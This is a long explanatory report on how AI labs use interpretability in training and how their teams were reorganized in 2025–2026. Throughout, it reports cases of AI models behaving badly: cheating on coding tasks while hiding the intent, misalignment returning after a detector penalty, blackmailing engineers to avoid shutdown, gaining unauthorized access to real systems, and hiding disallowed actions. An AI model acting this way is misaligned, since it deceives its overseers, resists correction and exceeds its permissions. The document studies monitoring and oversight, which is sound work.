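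OpenAI has seen this with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker studied a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks. When they penalized it for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to stop mentioning the intention but often kept cheating. OpenAI had already guarded against this in deliberative alignment, a 2024 method for teaching models the company's safety rules. During reinforcement learning, the model that graded the answers could not see the chain of thought, so training did not directly reward making the reasoning look good.

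A model's reasoning can become less informative even when it is hidden from the grader, because training still changes the model that writes it. Google DeepMind's team warned that a change in training could accidentally make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's persona researchers also found chains of thought useful, since misaligned models sometimes mentioned having a "bad boy persona", but cautioned that chains of thought might not stay informative. If they don't, developers will depend more on detectors that read activations, and will lose more if training against those detectors makes them less reliable.

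BLOCK-EM shows that something similar can happen inside a model. With longer training, misalignment returned even though the penalty was still suppressing the original 20 features. An auditor who checked only those features could have concluded that the model was safe. The model was small and its training data pushed it towards bad advice, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in normal post-training.

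The objection applies much less to preventative steering and CAFT, which don't score the model on a detector's output and so don't directly reward hiding. Filtering data with a persona vector is also less risky than putting the vector in the reward, because the model does not learn from the vector's reading of its own activations. Some risk remains because the model still trains on any bad data the vector fails to flag, and an audit using the same vector may then miss the same fault.

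### Replies from Google DeepMind and Goodfire

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind defended research on using internals in training, which it called an "emerging, exciting area". It argued that training determines most of a model's safety properties, so new ways to influence training are valuable. It accepted that enough training pressure would break any of these methods, but thought they could still push a model towards one of two solutions that fit the data about equally well. Once the model has learned the better solution, training puts little pressure on it to switch to the other. The team was most interested in faults that are hard to fix with data, such as behaving well only in training. More examples of good behaviour may not help much with that fault, because the model already behaves well on them.

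Thomas McGrath, who earlier studied AlphaZero at DeepMind, makes a stronger case in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He wants developers to see what a model would learn from each training example and choose which parts to keep. For example, a model that learns mathematics from solutions written in pirate-speak will also learn to talk like a pirate. McGrath says that deleting the pirate-speak direction from each weight update fails because the model learns to talk like a pirate in another way. He prefers methods that don't work against the training algorithm.

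Goodfire used a hallucination probe as a reward but ran it on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Because the probe never reads the activations of the model in training, that model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. According to McGrath, hallucinations fell, the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations. The model could still learn to raise its reward by writing false statements that the probe doesn't detect in the frozen copy's activations.

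To preserve independent evidence, McGrath proposes using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while tests before release can use slower tools, such as models that describe activations in words. BLOCK-EM gives this idea some support, because a fresh search found features that the penalty had not covered. But many tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that evades detection by one tool may evade others too. McGrath acknowledges this and says any such solution would need extensive testing before anyone used it to train a leading model.

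Goodfire was founded to develop and apply interpretability, and it announced a new funding round in February 2026. It stands to gain if developers use these methods in training, which is a reason to wait for independent tests of the hallucination result. However, readers can judge the argument for separate training and testing tools without relying on the company.

### Separate signals and separate teams

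A lab can keep a detector out of training without separating its developers from the people who train the model. One team could build two probes, using the first in the reward and the second only for the audit. OpenAI's researchers set up the training so that the grader could not see the chain of thought, and the same people could have run both the training and a monitor that read the reasoning.

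Separate teams don't guarantee an independent audit either. If an audit team tells the post-training team which features looked suspicious, and the post-training team adjusts its data until those features stop activating, the audit has become part of the training. This can happen by email between people who report to different executives. It is sometimes harmless. When auditors traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers to mistranslated examples, anyone could check the examples directly, so correcting them would not depend on trusting the interpretability tool. The danger is greater when the only evidence of a fix is that the detector no longer responds.

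Separate teams can still help, because people under pressure to release a model may be tempted to train on a detector reserved for testing. But the detector's value depends on a rule about which signals developers may train on and a record of when they have used them. McGrath notes that Dario Amodei discussed keeping interpretability as a test set in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic could reserve some of its tools this way while its interpretability and post-training researchers worked together on others.

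## 2025–2026: reorganizations that moved the boundary

A rule about which signals developers may train on can work in almost any organization, but everyday contact between teams depends partly on who manages them. OpenAI and Anthropic moved people between teams in 2025 and 2026. Most of these moves brought safety staff closer to the people who train models, and public accounts of the moves seldom mention interpretability.

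| Date | Change | Effect on interpretability | Effect on post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic forms a Safeguards Research Team | Indirect: its members later develop probes | None |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's Model Behavior team joins Post Training | None | Direct |
| February 2026 | OpenAI ends its Mission Alignment team | None | None |
| July 2026 | OpenAI puts its safety teams under Mia Glaese | Unclear | Partial |
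| August 2026 | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security | None | None |
| By November 2026 | Anthropic's Alignment team both trains and tests Claude | None | Direct |
| November 2026 | OpenAI agrees to let Goodfire's researchers study its training runs | Direct | Direct |
| November 2026 | Anthropic moves over 100 more people to safety projects | Unclear | Earlier transfers took staff from reinforcement learning |
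| December 2026 | Anthropic's Interpretability team announces new priorities | Direct | Indirect |

### OpenAI's Model Behavior and Mission Alignment teams

In August 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the Model Behavior team would join the larger Post Training team. Model Behavior had about 14 researchers, who shaped how OpenAI's models interact with people. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, based on Chen's memo, reports that the team would now answer to Max Schwarzer, the head of Post Training. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the change. Joanne Jang, Model Behavior's founding leader, left the team to start OAI Labs, a group that would design interfaces for working with AI.

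A chatbot's personality comes largely from the example answers and reward used to train it, so the people who decided how ChatGPT should behave had depended on another team to make it behave that way. The memo came four months after a change to the reward had made GPT-4o sycophantic, which suggests a connection but does not prove one.

OpenAI's interpretability researchers were also studying personality in 2025, when they found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations. The reorganization joined the two teams that worked on the released product's character, but as far as TechCrunch's account shows, it did not involve the interpretability researchers.

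OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The team's name caused some confusion, but its closure had nothing to do with interpretability or post-training. The Next Web, in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, calls it the successor to Superalignment, the research team that OpenAI dissolved in 2024, but OpenAI described it as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". Data Phoenix, relaying a report by the newsletter Platformer, says the team also checked whether the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. OpenAI moved the team's six or seven members to similar work elsewhere, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist".

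A different team handled technical alignment. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, described the company's safety groups during Elon Musk's legal fight with Sam Altman. According to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, these included an alignment team that helped train models to "align with human values".

### OpenAI's safety teams under a research executive

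OpenAI made a broader change in July 2026. In a memo first reported by Wired, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily.

The Next Web lists model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and rule-based rewards among Heidecke's responsibilities. Rule-based rewards are a post-training method that scores a model's answers against written rules. The safety organization had therefore contributed to alignment fine-tuning before the July change, which put that work under an executive who was also responsible for research.

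Chen wrote that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics replied that safety staff who report to research managers have less independence, and less leverage to delay or stop a product, than staff with their own management.

Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different stages of the work. Someone who joins while colleagues are still planning a training run can propose a new data filter or a change to the reward. A week before launch, it is usually too late for either. But an auditor whose manager is also responsible for research progress may find it harder to insist that a model is not ready. The merger should make it easier to get safety methods into training, but it should also make release audits somewhat less independent.

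David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in October, and his criticisms raised doubts about how much reporting lines could achieve. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that companies need to look beyond specific rules to their culture. Robinson had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also regarded alignment as a scientific problem that nobody yet knew how to solve, even with more people and effort. If he is right, involving safety staff earlier will help only where they already have a method that works. Achiam, who was still at OpenAI, agreed that safety practices from other fields had not become established in AI.

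The same week, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. He thought the firings might discourage others from working openly with outside evaluators, whether or not OpenAI was justified. There is no sign that the firings affected the interpretability team.

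### Who manages interpretability at OpenAI?

No public source shows who OpenAI's interpretability researchers report to now. In the last documented arrangement, they worked on the Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever until May 2024. Besides alignment, Kolter named the safety systems, preparedness and model policy teams, and others that work on investigations. He said other teams had taken over some of Superalignment's research but, in The Verge's short account, did not say which.

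It is unclear whether Glaese manages interpretability, post-training, both or neither. The Next Web's opening describes a merger of the safety and research teams under one leader. Taken literally, this puts interpretability under Glaese whether OpenAI counts it as safety or as research. But in the part of the memo that The Next Web describes, Chen moved only the safety teams, and Post Training had its own head within research a year earlier.

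### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI was also looking for interpretability researchers outside the company. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire in recent months. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had studied image networks with Chris Olah at OpenAI and was now at Goodfire.

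In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition, the theory that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated features. He went back to InceptionV1, the image network that Olah's group had studied, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. He attributes this to design flaws that overfilled the later layers and to weak interpretability tools that made those layers look even messier. Designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn. Cammarata reports that with these changes, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

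This is less certain for language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses he classified had one main function, often with smaller related ones. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work an important advance but warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with earlier, much lower ones. He also quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited reactions came from OpenAI employees outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was only fine.

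If Cammarata is right, researchers could interpret neurons directly, without first using SAEs to untangle them. That would remove much of the technical reason for separate software. Researchers would still have to show that their interpretations help a post-training team improve a model.

The Information reported that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reporting, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another role. On 16 November OpenAI instead made agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse its models' internals, mainly to monitor, debug and align training runs.

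The other three assessors will also examine training, but their assignments focus less on model internals. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to investigate, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI uses in post-training.

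The Goodfire agreement is the closest documented connection between interpretability researchers and OpenAI's training runs, and it goes through another company. The assessors can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and the engineers responsible, depending on what their assessment requires. If Goodfire's findings lead to changes in a training run, that would suggest shared access to code can make up for organizational distance within a company, as it seems to in open-source projects.

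Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make safety improvements, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. Using Goodfire's tools to correct a training run also makes them less useful as an independent check on that run. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns. The agreements also fall well short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. They are brief pilots, and the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages or talk freely with everyone there.

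### Google DeepMind

The clearest change at Google DeepMind was in what interpretability researchers worked on. The team turned to practical problems in December 2025, and the larger safety group it belonged to put more effort into production work in 2026. The evidence that Anca Dragan managed both interpretability and Gemini Safety dates from August 2024, so it can't establish who managed them more than two years later.

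Individual researchers can also carry knowledge from one kind of work to the other. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* with seven others, moved in June 2026 to work on aligning models during training. That paper had announced the team's change of course. His move shows that an interpretability researcher could see training as the next place to work on the same problems, though one career move is not evidence of a company policy.

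### Anthropic's Alignment team trains and tests

In 2023 Anthropic distinguished between "blue team" research, which developed training methods, and "red team" research, which looked for flaws in those methods. By November 2026 its Alignment team did both. The team's page describes researchers who develop "methods, environments, and datasets for training Claude" and try to give it the ideal persona for an assistant. (Environments are the tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning.) It also lists evaluation and oversight, including tests of whether the models stay honest and harmless in many situations.

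Interpretability has its own page. Anthropic already listed Interpretability and Alignment as separate teams in November 2025, according to an archived copy of its research page. Anthropic's public pages do not establish when alignment training became part of the Alignment team's work. The one-sentence description of Alignment does not mention training in either the November 2025 copy or the December 2026 version of the *Research* page, so the older wording is not evidence that the team took on this work later.

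The evidence is better on when testing and training became more closely connected. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) explains that the Claude 4 models, released in 2025, were the first whose alignment the company assessed during training. The assessment revealed several problems, including agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions to deal with a dilemma. In one fictional scenario, models from several developers blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic concluded that its safety training needed to improve and has since made significant changes to it.

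This makes it unlikely that Anthropic had a general policy of separating the people who check models from those who train them. It may still have wanted to keep interpretability independent, since that team remained separate. But interpretability researchers were already helping with release audits of models that the Alignment team helped train, so any independence depended more on how Anthropic used their findings than on the team's place in the organization.

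The Safeguards Research Team may have done more to bring white-box methods to users. Anthropic announced the team in 2025, after publishing the first Constitutional Classifiers. It was led by Mrinank Sharma and had nine other members. The team would study jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and ways to monitor models for misuse and misalignment, and would work closely with the larger Safeguards organization, which builds the infrastructure for deployed safety measures.

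Sharma, Jerry Wei and Alwin Peng, all members of the new team, later worked on Anthropic's activation probes. A change in structure therefore came before a white-box method reached production, as the structural explanation predicts. But the probes also saved computation, which gave Anthropic another strong reason to adopt them, so creating the team may have sped up adoption without being necessary for it. The new team also brought researchers closer to the engineers who deploy safeguards, and it required no change to the relationship between interpretability and post-training.

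### Transfers to safety work

Anthropic's two large staff transfers in 2026 were meant to strengthen safety and security more generally. On 31 August, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, the company announced that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* calls this a secondment, which suggests the engineers may return to product work.

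Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on two alignment faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. More security engineers could help with operational security but not with the alignment faults, which require changes to training.

However, Anthropic extended some monitoring to training. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic applied similar protections to its reinforcement learning environments, but did not say whether the classifier reads activations or only the model's actions, so it may not involve interpretability.

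The second transfer had more to do with post-training. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

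These people know the training and serving software that interpretability methods have to work with. Moving them into monitoring could do more to get those methods used in production than putting interpretability and post-training under the same manager. But Anthropic did not name interpretability among the destinations or say how many people were going to each kind of project. Many may have gone to security, where the company had recently found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its own systems.

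Amodei also said Anthropic was assessing the safety and "monitorability" of major algorithmic advances before using them in training. Monitorability is how easily people can detect a model's problems, for instance from its written reasoning. A more efficient design could make that reasoning less informative, and the assessment lets safety staff object before the company adopts the design.

### The Interpretability team's new priorities

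Three days after Amodei's announcement, Anthropic's Interpretability team announced its own change of direction. For most of its history, the team had worked on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking a model into parts that people can interpret, then describing how those parts together produce its behaviour. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year. It now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

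The team's two main practical aims are to monitor models for misalignment that they don't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how they apply what they learned in training to new situations.

Lindsey's main argument for the change is that safety work now needs interpretability to explain misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens in training and after release, and predict how future training will affect a model's alignment. The older plan might eventually have helped with all three, but Anthropic already had models that were misbehaving.

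The work is urgent partly because behavioural methods are becoming less useful. More capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, in which case a monitor that reads only the text would miss more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This strengthens the case for white-box monitors, but they still have to work well enough to make up for what no longer appears in the text. Lindsey therefore wants the team to improve and evaluate these methods as well as deploy them.

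Investigating incidents is another reason. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. To explain such cases to the public, a company often needs to know what the model was "thinking" or which part of its situation led to the decision. The team had put considerable work into investigating the cybersecurity incidents and another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. According to CNA, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, unlike in the earlier incidents.

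Interpretability and post-training overlap most in the study of generalization. If interpretability researchers could predict effects such as emergent misalignment from a model's internals, the post-training team could change the data before starting a long run.

The basic research has changed too. Lindsey describes new work on model cognition "at different levels of abstraction", so the team no longer relies only on breaking models into their smallest interpretable parts. Two recent projects on Anthropic's Interpretability team page seem to fit this description. In one, researchers found a kind of mental workspace in Claude that holds thoughts missing from its output. In the other, they examined how a model represents emotions and what those representations do. Such findings may be useful even before researchers can explain every underlying component.

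The new priorities make the Interpretability team more dependent on other teams, even though it remains separate. It may need to search the training data to find the cause of a behaviour, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. It also needs access to the model during a training run in order to monitor the run. Neither task requires using activations in the reward, so the post-training team could keep its training algorithm unchanged.

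The sequence of events also suggests that practical use came before the formal change in priorities. Anthropic had used interpretability in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and announced probes for cyber misuse in February 2026. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned to practical problems a year before Anthropic published its statement. That team had shared a manager with Gemini's safety trainers, while Anthropic's team had no documented link of that kind. Because the two teams moved in the same direction from different organizational positions, the shift is easier to explain by what models had begun to do and which methods had proved useful than by who managed the researchers.
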